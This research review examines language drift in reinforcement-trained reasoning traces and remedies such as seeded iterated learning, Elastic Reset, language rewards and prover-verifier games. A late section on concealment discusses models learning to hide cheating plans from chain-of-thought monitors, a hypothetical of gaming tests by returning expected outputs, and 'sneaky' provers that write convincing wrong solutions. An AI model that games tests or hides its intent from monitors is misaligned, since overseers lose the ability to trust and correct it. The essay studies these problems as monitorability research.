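A reasoning model could easily face the same conflict. The equivalent remedy would be to keep training it on human solutions during RLVR. The same mechanism should apply, since each human example directly rewards human wording. But published solutions rarely look like reasoning in progress, and DeepSeek-AI point out that human solutions often leave out the checking and reflection a model needs. Very hard problems may have no human solutions. Supervised self-play is therefore most promising on familiar tasks, where strong pretraining probably already keeps drift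 small.

### Seeded iterated learning

Imitation can also help without any further human data. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) start with agents that have already learned English and then repeat the following steps:

1. Copy the current speaker and listener (the students) to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the game's reward for a short period.
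3. Let the teacher speaker write messages for many inputs, choosing the most likely word each time.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate these messages for a limited number of steps.
5. Train the student listener to use the new speaker's messages, then start again.

The student learns about the task only from the teacher's messages, never directly from the reward. The method relies on imitation to remove some of the teacher's odd usage. A network with limited training learns regular patterns more easily than exceptions, so the student should learn ordinary grammar more reliably than an arbitrary private code. This idea comes from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from the last.

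The researchers tested seeded iterated learning on the translation game. Before the game, the speaker's English score was 29.4 and the German score was 15.7. Training on reward alone raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Capping message length reduced the English drop to 6.0 points. With seeded iterated learning, the German score rose by 12.6 points and the English score barely changed. Supervised self-play could match or slightly exceed this English score, but only with imitation weights that left the German score 0.9 to 3.6 points lower.

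Lu and colleagues also measured form and meaning separately. To measure form, they scored the messages with a language model of English. The messages' negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more probable text, fell by about 11%. To measure meaning, they had a second model use each message to pick the right picture out of 20, and its success rate stayed the same throughout training. The method thus made the English more fluent and kept its meaning roughly constant, though it still produced some sentences that did not fit the picture.

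Some direct evidence supports the proposed mechanism. In most rounds, the student's messages were more probable as English than those of the teacher it imitated. In a simpler game, the researchers let the student copy the probabilities behind the teacher's choices instead of just the messages. With this change, longer imitation damaged the language, apparently because the student could reproduce the teacher's habits too precisely.

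The length of the reward phase mattered too. If it was too short, imitation kept disrupting what the teacher had learned, and if it was too long, the teacher had already drifted by the time the student imitated it. When the researchers stopped the cycle partway and continued with reward alone, the English score fell sharply, so the method had limited drift without removing the pressure that caused it.

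Seeded iterated learning has a weakness of its own. Without human examples, the students became worse at predicting what human translators would write, even though their own messages were fluent. The supervised variant adds the human examples back, but only for the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{game}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{human}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate teacher}}$$

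The student therefore trains on only one loss. This variant avoided the late collapse seen in supervised self-play and reached the highest English score of the methods compared, with similar task success. It predicted human translations better than plain seeded iterated learning, but not as well as supervised self-play. Mixing human examples into the student's training instead was unstable, and even the best setting did worse.

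### DeepSeek-R1's supervised rounds

DeepSeek-AI followed a similar pattern after R1-Zero's traces proved hard to read. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the pipeline for R1, R1-Zero's successor, as alternating between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The developers first collected several R1-Zero traces for each of thousands of problems. They kept those with correct answers and a readable format, using rules to remove repetition and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a more natural, conversational style, and a language model rewrote more using these as examples. The model also translated each trace into the language of the question before annotators checked the results.

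The developers trained R1 on this small collection, applied reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to generate new traces for a second round of supervised training. They dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and kept about 600,000 correct ones. They then added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

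The scores below are percentages from the stages of this process. CNMO, like AIME, is a mathematics competition, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
| R1 after the rewritten traces | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| R1 after its first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
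| R1 after the large supervised round | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

R1 started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the same base model as R1-Zero, and at the stage shown in the second row had learned from only a few thousand traces. Its low scores there therefore do not mean that imitation destroyed R1-Zero's abilities. The final R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but 9 points lower on CNMO and 4 lower on GPQA. Training for readability may have lowered those two scores, but the models differ in too many other ways to say how much of the gap it explains.

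The process seems to have produced readable traces, judging by nostalgebraist's repeat of the R1 experiment. But this is weak support for seeded iterated learning, because DeepSeek-AI relied on filters and rewriting, while Lu and colleagues relied on the limits of imitation. R1's large supervised round contained about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens, which is enough text for a large model to learn many odd habits.

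Imitation alone passes on drift that has already occurred, since the student's loss covers every token. The success of R1's supervised rounds therefore depends on what the filters could detect. Filters for repetition and mixed languages would catch loops of "disclaim" and stray Chinese characters, but would miss a fluent sentence in which "scoreboard" meant a hidden grader. Suppose 10% of traces contain such a sentence, 10% independently contain a loop, and the filter removes nine in ten of the traces with loops. Only about 1% of the remaining traces then contain a loop, but 10% still contain the shifted meaning.

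Rewriting a trace might remove a private term if the rewriter notices it and knows what it means. But it can also replace an accurate record of odd reasoning with smooth text that the original model never used. DeepSeek-AI acknowledge that R1's vivid, first-person style mainly reflects their own design choices. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. The developers made this change largely because users preferred it, and they warn that it may lead people to trust the model too much.

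### Going back to earlier weights

By starting R1 from the base model, DeepSeek-AI kept R1-Zero's selected traces and discarded its weights. A method from 2023 called Elastic Reset makes smaller returns of this kind throughout training. The trainer keeps a running average $\bar\theta$ of the model's weights $\theta$, updated at each step as

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

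with $\eta$ slightly below 1. At regular intervals, the trainer sets the model's weights to this average, then sets the average back to the initial weights. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.995, the average starts at the initial weights, and the model stays at a fixed distance from them. After 100 steps the average has covered about 39% of that distance, so the reset takes the model back more than halfway.

The method relies on the model recovering its reward soon after each reset, before it drifts as far again. In tests, it reached higher reward with less drift than other methods in the same number of steps. It performed best on a small game of translating through an intermediate language, like the one Lee and colleagues designed, and also did well on generating film reviews with a chosen sentiment. It also made a 7-billion-parameter chatbot for technical questions better at its task and better aligned.

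Elastic Reset moves the model back towards its starting point, whereas DeepSeek-AI's changing reference moves towards the model. Unlike a penalty on text, a reset also doesn't depend on detecting drift. A private meaning for "tree" is stored in the weights just as bad grammar is, so a reset should weaken both.

The main doubt is whether reasoning models would recover as quickly after a reset. A chatbot can probably relearn a tone or a format in a few steps. But if a reasoning model took thousands of steps to find a rare solution to a hard problem, a reset could make that solution too unlikely to appear in its samples again. Resets can also only restore the initial model's language, so they would preserve any odd habits that model had learned from a predecessor's traces.

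### A reward for staying in one language

For language mixing, DeepSeek-AI also used a narrower remedy. During R1's reinforcement learning they added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

A trace for an English question with 190 English words out of 200 earns a reward of 0.95. The developers added this reward directly to the others, so switching languages for a tenth of the words lowers the total by 0.1. A switch of that size is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. This deters switching much more strongly than R1-Zero's KL penalty does.

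DeepSeek-AI compared training with and without this reward and found that it slightly reduced performance. They accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable traces. In the small model cited in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a similar reward did not reduce accuracy. Both results suggest that keeping to one language reduces performance little, if at all, although neither covers the hardest tasks, where a model might gain more from switching languages.

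The remedy also does not fully prevent the language mixing it targets. DeepSeek-AI still saw frequent mixing in the later stage of training, especially when the prompts were in several languages. R1 may reason in English when someone asks a question in a language other than English or Chinese.

This reward has no counterpart in the agent experiments, whose speakers had only English words. It measures one visible symptom, so we can expect it to work on other models with that symptom. It does nothing about the kinds of drift that the games produced. A trace gets the full reward even if it repeats "overshadow" a thousand times or uses "Redwood" for every evaluator.

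### When training on traces makes them worse

Evidence from OpenAI's o3 suggests that training on traces can itself reduce legibility. Bronson Schoen at first attributed the model's strange traces entirely to reinforcement learning for capabilities. Schoen later gained access to versions from before o3's safety training and found that their traces lacked the extreme repetition of phrases such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". The repetition appeared mainly after OpenAI applied deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules, partly by having it imitate chosen traces.

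The timing is suggestive, but outsiders cannot tell whether something else that changed between the versions, such as a fault in training, played a part. Schoen doesn't claim that imitating traces must harm legibility. The example traces may have contained o3's habits. If OpenAI selected them for how well they reasoned about the rules, without checking their style, imitation could have reinforced any odd phrases that accompanied good reasoning.

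R1 is evidence that safety training need not have this effect. DeepSeek-AI's reward model for harmlessness judged the whole response, including the trace, while the one for helpfulness judged only the final summary. R1's traces were still readable when its provider ran it properly. However, these rewards applied only during the last 400 steps of training, and R1 had already learned from a large collection of filtered traces.

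The o3 case also involves two separate problems that may need different remedies. The unusual uses of "scoreboard" and "watchers" became more common before the safety training, while the loops came mostly after it. A filter for repetition might have prevented the loops, but it would not have affected the unusual uses. A strong KL penalty during the earlier training might have slowed the growth of those uses, but only slightly if each word was already plausible where it appeared.

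OpenAI kept using its safety method even though o3's traces had become less legible, so Schoen expects developers to accept such losses again when a method makes a product safer. Schoen would prefer them to leave the trace out of safety training altogether, for instance by designing tasks that a model can solve only by reasoning carefully about the rules. Developers could then use the trace as an independent check on whether the training had worked. The remedies for drift conflict with this proposal to different degrees. A KL penalty or a language reward mostly affects wording, but training a model to imitate selected traces also teaches it what to think about. A monitor may then find good reasoning simply because the developer trained the model to display it.

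## Remedies that change who must understand the text

A developer can also try to limit drift by controlling who has to understand the text. In the agent experiments, researchers kept the listener fixed, gave the speaker several partners, replaced the listener repeatedly, or tied the words to pictures. A reasoning model has no separate listener, so most of these remedies would require a developer to add one.

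### Fixed listeners and communities

A speaker can't teach private meanings to a frozen listener. In the picture game, freezing the listener made two of three retrained speakers easier for people to understand. Vaduguru and colleagues also used a frozen listener.

A speaker can still exploit a frozen listener's mistakes. Suppose the listener tends to choose pictures of tents when it reads "camping camping". The speaker then earns reward for writing that phrase when the target is a tent, and training never corrects the listener. This may be why the reward-finetuned speaker in the picture game still drifted somewhat with a frozen listener.

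A speaker benefits less from exploiting one listener's mistakes if it also has to talk to other listeners. Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, tested this idea with conversations about photographs. A question bot sees only a photograph's caption, while an answer bot also sees the photograph. In each of ten rounds, the question bot asks a question, receives an answer, and estimates the photograph's features, a list of 4,096 numbers from an image-recognition network. Both bots earn reward when the estimate improves. Before the game, they learn from human conversations about the same kind of photograph.

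When one question bot and one answer bot trained only with each other, their language drifted. The question bot asked "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?", and the answer bot replied "you couldn't be late teens, his". The researchers then trained one question bot with three answer bots, and one answer bot with three question bots, picking a pair at random for each batch of photographs. They asked 61 people to rank the resulting conversations about 102 photographs from 1 (best) to 4. The table gives the average ranks.

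| Training | Grammar of questions | Grammar of answers | Relevance of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human conversations only | 2.16 | 2.20 | 2.09 |
| Game with a single pair | 3.67 | 3.75 | 3.77 |
| Game with one question bot, three answer bots | 2.24 | 2.05 | 2.28 |
| Game with three question bots, one answer bot | 1.91 | 1.98 | 1.84 |

By these rankings, the communities wrote about as well as the bots trained only on human conversations, which had never played the game. Those bots got worse at identifying the photograph as the conversation went on, but all the bots that had played the game, including the communities, stayed stable.

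Having several partners seems to have reduced drift in the communities, apart from any effect of less training. Three bots that shared a role each trained on about a third of the batches, but the one bot without a counterpart in its role trained on every batch, and its grammar was also far better than in the single pair. The partners all knew English at the start, which gave them a common language that no private convention could easily replace.

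### New listeners and pictures

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, trained a speaker with a series of new listeners. The speaker described 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes, in two-symbol messages, and the listener had to pick the right object out of five. Every 6,000 training steps, the researchers replaced the listener with an untrained one while the speaker kept learning, so the speaker had 50 listeners over 300,000 steps. A control speaker kept the same listener throughout.

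Both speakers reached a success rate of about 97%, but their languages differed in structure. Topographic similarity, the correlation between how alike two objects are and how alike their messages are, averaged 0.59 with new listeners and 0.51 without. In one of the best languages, a pink circle was "fc", a pink square "fg" and a red square "cg", so a listener could work out most of the code from a few examples. Fresh listeners learned the languages trained with new listeners faster than the control languages, which became harder to teach as training went on.

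Surprisingly, a larger group of listeners helped less. Topographic similarity was about 0.56 when the researchers replaced ten listeners at different times, and 0.59 when they replaced all ten at once. Li and Bowling conclude that abrupt change is important. A likely reason is that the speaker's reward was the average over all its listeners, so confusing one beginner lowered that reward only slightly.

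These speakers invented their codes from scratch, so the result is limited evidence about drift from English. An untrained listener learns a regular code quickly whether or not it resembles a human language, so replacing the listener with an untrained network would not bring a drifted speaker back to English. The new listener would have to know English from the start, as the agents in seeded iterated learning did.

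Grounding relies on a fact outside the text. In the translation game, Lee and colleagues saw no swaps such as "punk" for "child" once they added grounding to the language-model constraint. They had a separate model check each message against the picture. The single pair of bots that Agarwal and colleagues trained drifted even though every conversation was about a photograph. The photograph affected the bots' reward only through success at the game, which a private code can also achieve. So grounding also needs a model that can already match words to pictures.

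### Adding a reader to reasoning training

Each of these remedies has at least a rough counterpart for reasoning models.

| Remedy in the games | What holds the language in place | Nearest counterpart in reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed listener | A reader that has not adapted to the writer | A frozen model that must reach the answer from the trace |
| Several partners | The language the partners already share | Readers from several model families |
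| New listeners | The need to be understood by a beginner | A reader restarted from its pretrained weights at intervals |
| Grounding in pictures | A known fact that the words must fit | A labelled object or quantity that the trace must identify correctly |

A frozen reader $p_F$ is fairly easy to add. One could write the reward for a trace $z$ and answer $y$ to a question $x$, where the correct answer is $y^*$, as

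$$R = \mathbb{1}[y = y^*] + \lambda\big(\log p_F(y^* \mid x, z) - \log p_F(y^* \mid x)\big)$$

The subtraction matters because the reader, unlike the listener in the picture game, sees the question and might solve it without the trace. If the reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 before reading the trace and 0.8 afterwards, the term in brackets is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

The obvious loophole is to state the answer, since a garbled trace that ends with "so the total is 16" would help the reader as much as a clear one. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that complete traces often work for other models, but cautions that this result alone does not show why. The trace may contain the answer, it may provide partial reasoning that the other model can continue, or its effect may depend on what that model can already do. To distinguish these explanations, the study gave models partial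 traces and either made them answer at once or let them continue reasoning.

A developer could similarly cut off the trace before the answer appears. Roytburg and colleagues did this to check their measure of how much a trace helps weaker models, keeping only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared. The ranking of the reasoning models stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.84, so the traces must have contained something besides the answer that weaker models could use. But no one had trained the reasoning models to write traces that please a reader, and such training might make the loophole much more common.

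*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports gains in verifiability from training with such a reward, but there is still little other evidence. Roytburg and colleagues mention work from 2026 that used transfer to other models as a training signal. This training improved the models' abilities and reduced the number of examples they needed, but the work did not show whether the traces became more legible. A developer also cannot simply use an existing reward model as the reader, because Roytburg and colleagues found that open reward models' scores did not track how useful a trace was to weaker models.

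### Prover-verifier games

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the best test of a reader-based remedy, and the only one here in which people read a language model's solutions. The researchers trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

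OpenAI researchers first trained a prover for correct answers alone. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. The contractors were slower and less accurate with this prover's solutions than with the original model's, especially on problems the prover could not reliably solve. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors.

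This is important evidence for the default claim because it involves a large pretrained model and human readers. The training even included a small KL penalty. But some of the extra errors may come from length rather than language drift, since a long solution is harder to check in 45 seconds even if every sentence is clear.

The remedy is a game with several rounds, each with the following steps:

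1. Restart the verifier from its initial weights and train it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from all earlier rounds.
2. Restart the prover and train it in two roles, which it receives through the prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it should write incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
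3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

The sneaky role is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses. In one problem, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then correctly multiplies the result by 5, which makes the father 75 instead of 45. If the verifier accepts this solution, it becomes a training example, and the same trick should fail in the next round.

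For a solution whose score is $V'$ above the average for its problem and role, the reward that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} c\,h\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and $h$ is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores 0.6 above average earns 0.6, and an equally convincing wrong solution earns −0.6. A correct solution that scores below average earns −1, so in this example the prover gets a lower reward for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a convincing wrong one. A reward that put correctness first made training less effective, though the researchers did not test the resulting solutions on people.

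By the end, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, and the prover was considerably more accurate than that model. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as about 60% for the legible prover and 80% for the one trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". It may overstate how much accuracy a model must lose to write readably. For instance, the prover's two roles share weights, which Kirchner and colleagues suspect hurt the helpful one.

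The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to follow. The researchers did not tune every setting, but they suspect that a very weak verifier cannot check the work at all, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. If so, a reasoning model would be a poor choice of reader for its own traces.

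This method combines several ingredients from the agent experiments. The verifier starts each round like a new listener who already knows English, and the stored answers provide an outside fact. However, training requires correct answers, and the experiments covered only one set of fairly easy problems. The solutions also served as both the model's reasoning and its explanation, whereas current reasoning models usually write a long trace before a separate response.

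### Translating a finished solution

Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating these two jobs. One model would reason in any form, and another would turn its reasoning into a proof that people could check. Kim and Lee built such a system by training a solver for correctness, freezing it, and then training a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The translator lost reward if it changed the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, the translator received the correct answer so that it could more easily avoid that answer.

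A 7-billion-parameter Llama model used as the solver was 57.0% accurate on a set of school mathematics problems, and the translator was 56.9% accurate. Ordinary prover-verifier training with a similar model reached 22.3%. The comparison somewhat favors the translator, which could read a complete solution before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover might have done better if it had also been able to reason first. They did not test the translations on people, though the examples seemed to become shorter and better structured.

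The translation may be all that someone needs to check an answer, but it is much less useful for monitoring a model's reasoning. The translator was "faithful" 99.8% of the time only in the sense that its final answer matched the solver's. If a solver reached 16 by a shortcut, the translator could still present a proper derivation of 16, and the solver's own trace would remain as unreadable as before.

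### Pictures as a check on reasoning

Grounding is easiest to apply to models that reason about pictures. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao et al., 2026) studies a task in which a model must find an object that serves a stated purpose. Asked for something to hold soapy water, for example, the model might reason that a bucket would do and then draw a box around it. The usual reward depends on how well the box overlaps the correct one, so the model can earn it even if its reasoning names a different object. In the paper's examples, models draw the right box but call a tray a bucket, or a pair of scissors a knife.

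The researchers call this "thinking drift" and measured it on 10,000 test examples, before and after 500 steps of training with this reward. The share of examples with a correct box but the wrong named object rose from 4.01% to 4.98%, while the share with a correct box rose from 61.4% to 62.7%. The additional correct boxes explain little of this increase, because the first share would have risen only to 4.10% if the proportion of correct boxes with the wrong name had stayed the same.

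Among the boxes that training newly corrected, 15.8% had the wrong name, compared with 6.5% of the correct boxes before training. The newly corrected boxes come from examples that the model had previously failed, which are presumably harder to name too, so this larger contrast is weaker evidence than the overall rise, which is small. The researchers also checked the name in the model's answer as a proxy and did not judge the text of the trace. A wrong name may just mean that the model failed to recognise the object. To show semantic drift, they would have to find a word that consistently takes on a new meaning, as "punk" did.

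Their remedy checks whether the trace makes the reference answer more likely. After the model has written a trace $T$, the researchers replace its answer with the reference answer $a^*$, which contains the object's name and box, and average the probabilities that the model gives to its $L$ tokens:

$$R_{\text{think}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \pi\big(a^*_t \mid x, T, a^*_{<t}\big)$$

Another reward subtracts 0.1 from the overlap of the model's own box and multiplies the result by this score. If the thinking score is 0.9 and the overlap is 0.8, the model earns an extra 0.63. If the box misses completely with the same thinking score, the model loses 0.09. This reward helped only when used together with the thinking score.

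With both rewards, the share of correctly named objects rose from 83.7% to 86.6% for ordinary requests and from 71.5% to 75.0% for unusual ones. The share with both the name and the box correct rose by about two points for both. Sun and colleagues do not report how much drift remained, but subtracting the share with both correct from the share with a correct box puts it at about 5% of examples. This is no lower than the rate in their measurement of drift, although the training there differed in other ways. So the remedy improved the model's reasoning and its boxes, but the results do not show that it reduced thinking drift.

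The reference answer seems to be essential. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for being confident in its own answer, it named slightly fewer objects correctly than with no thinking reward. However, the reader is still the model in training. If it came to use "bucket" for trays in its traces but wrote "tray" in its answers, it could still earn a high thinking score. A frozen reader would be less likely to connect "bucket" with trays, so it would better protect the word's ordinary meaning.

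### Whether a reader's reward teaches concealment

The main objection to all these methods is that they reward the trace for a reader's approval. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that such pressure can teach a model to hide its intent. Kirchner and colleagues warn that optimising a chain of thought may encourage this, which is one reason they suggest a separate translator.

A developer might reply that training can reward a trace for being understood without rewarding it for what it contains. Suppose a model has to write a sorting program, and its trace openly states a plan to cheat by returning the outputs that the tests expect. A monitor that reads the trace and penalises cheating gives the model a reason to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. If the model is instead rewarded when a reader correctly predicts the program from the trace, it has a reason to leave the plan in,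 because the plan helps the reader make that prediction.

This distinction answers part of the objection. The model is not directly penalized for admitting to something bad, and that penalty is probably the strongest incentive to hide it. But the model is rewarded only for giving the reader the information it needs for its task. If the reader can predict the program without knowing why the model chose to cheat, the model loses no reward by omitting its reasons, so a readable trace can still be incomplete.

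Closing the loophole for stated answers, by removing them before the reader sees the trace, also brings back pressure on content. Suppose a prompt accidentally includes the answer to Sarah's shopping problem, and the model writes, "The note gives the total as 16, so I'll use that." Once the developer removes the 16, this honest sentence barely helps the reader. An invented calculation of the cost of the notebooks and pens would let the reader work out the total, so it would get a higher reward. The reward therefore favours a false account of how the model got its answer, even though no one has judged the content.

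Prover-verifier games fall between the two kinds of reward. The verifier judges whether a solution is right, and a prover in the helpful role is rewarded for the verifier's approval only if the solution is correct. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover for approval alone, they found no clear improvement in people's judgments, but this was in a pilot study with design flaws. The full game ties the reward to correctness, but it also trains the same weights to write convincing errors in a sneaky role. Over the rounds, these errors became subtler, and in another flawed pilot people became worse at spotting them.

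A translator avoids the objection because the reader's reward never reaches the solver, but for the same reason it cannot keep the solver's trace readable. A developer who wants a readable trace has to put some training pressure on it. Rewarding the solver when a frozen reader can recover its answer from the trace, whether or not that answer is right, probably puts less pressure on the content than rewarding it for reasoning that a judge considers good. The solver could still give a clear but false explanation of its answer.

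## Experiments that would decide the question

There are four main explanations for strange reasoning traces, and most of the evidence so far fits more than one of them. The wording may drift because nothing rewards readability. It may be a code that helps the model reach its answer. It may be a leftover habit or noise that does no harm. Or the model may have learned the style from its training data. For each explanation, the table gives a result that would refute it for a particular word or passage.

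| Explanation | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Wandering | Separate training runs from one starting model keep giving the word the same new meaning, more often than that model's habits can explain |
| Useful code | Accuracy stays the same when researchers replace the passage with a strange passage from the model's trace for another problem |
| Harmless leftover or noise | Accuracy falls after that replacement |
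| Inherited style | The usage becomes common during training, although neither the starting model's data nor its samples contain it |

The replacement text should come from the model's own traces, because ordinary text there might disrupt the model's reasoning just by being unexpected. Deleting the original passage would be a worse test, because text can help a model even when it carries no information.

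A word's history can also be mixed, as it would be if a model inherited "overshadow" from an earlier model and only later started to use it for something. Researchers would have to repeat the tests during training to detect this. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a suitable schedule, evaluating models every 50 training steps on the same mathematics problems, crossword clues and sliding-block puzzles. Its 20 checkpoints gave 320,000 mathematics traces per run for a small model.

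Strange traces can accompany right answers without any reinforcement learning, so the explanation that models inherit them from training data may be stronger than it seems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on worked solutions to iGSM, a set of synthetic school mathematics problems, without using any reward. When they scrambled a small part of the training traces, the model still solved 99.9% of problems of familiar difficulty and 60.1% of the hardest ones, though none of its traces was a valid solution. A model trained on clean traces solved 100% and 58.0%.

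### A controlled experiment

The iGSM problems would also suit an experiment on drift. In one, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut), each salt marsh has three more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The model must calculate the number of organs in a marsh, modulo 23.

A program has the correct value of every named quantity, so it can provide the outside reference that reasoning traces usually lack. If "glands" started to stand for the number of ilea, the program could count how often this happened, much as Lee and colleagues counted uses of "punk" to mean "child". Free-form traces are harder to parse than the fixed format of the iGSM solutions, but a program could still match many names to the numbers that follow them.

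The problems must be long enough for the content of the trace to matter. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces from unrelated problems, and it still solved 82% of problems of familiar difficulty. It solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, apparently without using the content of its trace. At fifteen operations its accuracy was about 20%, not far above the 15% it would get by always answering zero. Larger models can probably do more steps without a trace, so researchers would first have to find the length at which each model starts to need one.

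Every run would use the same problem generator, the same reward for a correct answer, and GRPO with the same settings and number of updates. There would be no KL penalty. The experiment would then vary four factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Untrained; an early pretraining checkpoint; the final checkpoint of the same pretraining run |
| Reader that gives the answer | The writer itself; a separate copy that also trains; a separate frozen copy |
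| Cost of length | None; a small charge per token |
| Novelty | The starting model solves a problem in at least 16 of 64 attempts; in 1 to 8 of 64 |

A separate reader would see both the question and the trace, as a reasoning model does. Otherwise any difference between the conditions could come from the missing question.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, show that reinforcement learning can start from an early checkpoint. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way. Training from the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens raised accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems from about 2% to 18%. But some runs from checkpoints before 10 billion tokens failed, even though their training reward looked almost the same as in successful runs. A checkpoint at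 about 10 billion tokens would be safer.

The novelty levels adapt the bands that Bansal and colleagues used to separate easy from hard problems. The harder level still requires at least one success, because training needs a correct response to reinforce. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning helped most when a model had seen some hard problems in pretraining but had not mastered them.

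Some evidence suggests that the two levels would produce different kinds of learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning increased the frequency of moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent. These results concern the choice of moves, and wording may not change in the same way.

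The untrained models would serve only as a control, since they have no human language to drift from. They would need much shorter problems to earn any reward, nothing would be familiar to them, and a frozen untrained reader would be useless. That leaves four conditions for untrained models and 24 for the others. With five runs per condition, the experiment would take 140 runs, compared with the 30 in Sullivan and Koller's main experiment.

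### What to measure

Researchers would take five measurements of each starting model and each trained model, using the same test problems throughout:

- **Fluency:** the average log-probability of the trace under a frozen language model that takes no part in the training.
- **Word meanings:** how often a name consistently stands for the wrong quantity.
- **An outside reader's accuracy:** how often a weaker, frozen model can finish the problem from part of the trace.
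- **Reading between runs:** how well each model uses its own traces compared with those of other runs from the same start.
- **Swaps and paraphrases:** how much accuracy falls when the model has to answer from another problem's trace, or from a plain-English paraphrase of its own.

The second measurement has to look for consistent misuse of names, because harder problems can cause misuse without any drift in meaning. Even with clean training data and no reward, 31.6% of the correct answers that Puduppully and colleagues collected on their hardest problems came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had the right format and correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. A new meaning would show up as the same substitution across many problems.

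The outside reader should be weaker than the writer because a strong reader can fill in steps that the trace leaves out, as Roytburg and colleagues point out.

Swapping traces between problems and paraphrasing them are most informative together. Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right with its own traces and 20% with traces from other problems, so the content matters. If it still gets 78% right with a plain paraphrase, it was using the ordinary meaning of the words. If it gets only 45%, the paraphrase lost something the model used, possibly a private meaning. The paraphrasing model should not see the question, because it might repair the reasoning. Researchers would also have to paraphrase the starting model's traces for comparison, since careless paraphrasing could cause some of the loss.

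Sullivan and Koller ran the swap test without a paraphrase, so either plain English or a private code could explain the drops they found.

### What the three claims predict

The first and easiest case is ordinary RLVR, in which a strongly pretrained model reads its own traces, has no length penalty and trains on familiar problems. The default claim predicts that in most runs the wording of the traces will drift measurably from the starting model's, whereas it should hardly change if training only sharpens existing behaviour.

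The possibility claim implies no firm prediction for this condition. One run in which "glands" reliably came to mean ilea would confirm it, but five stable runs would not refute it, because if one run in five drifted on average, all five would be stable about a third of the time. This condition does not test the remedy claim, because nothing in the training limits drift.

A further experiment could change only the novelty of the problems. The default claim still predicts drift in most runs, while Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis predicts drift on new problems but not on familiar ones. If all five runs drifted on new problems and none did on familiar ones, the default claim would hold only for new problems. Five out of five would be fairly convincing, since it would happen only about 3% of the time if each run had an even chance of drifting.

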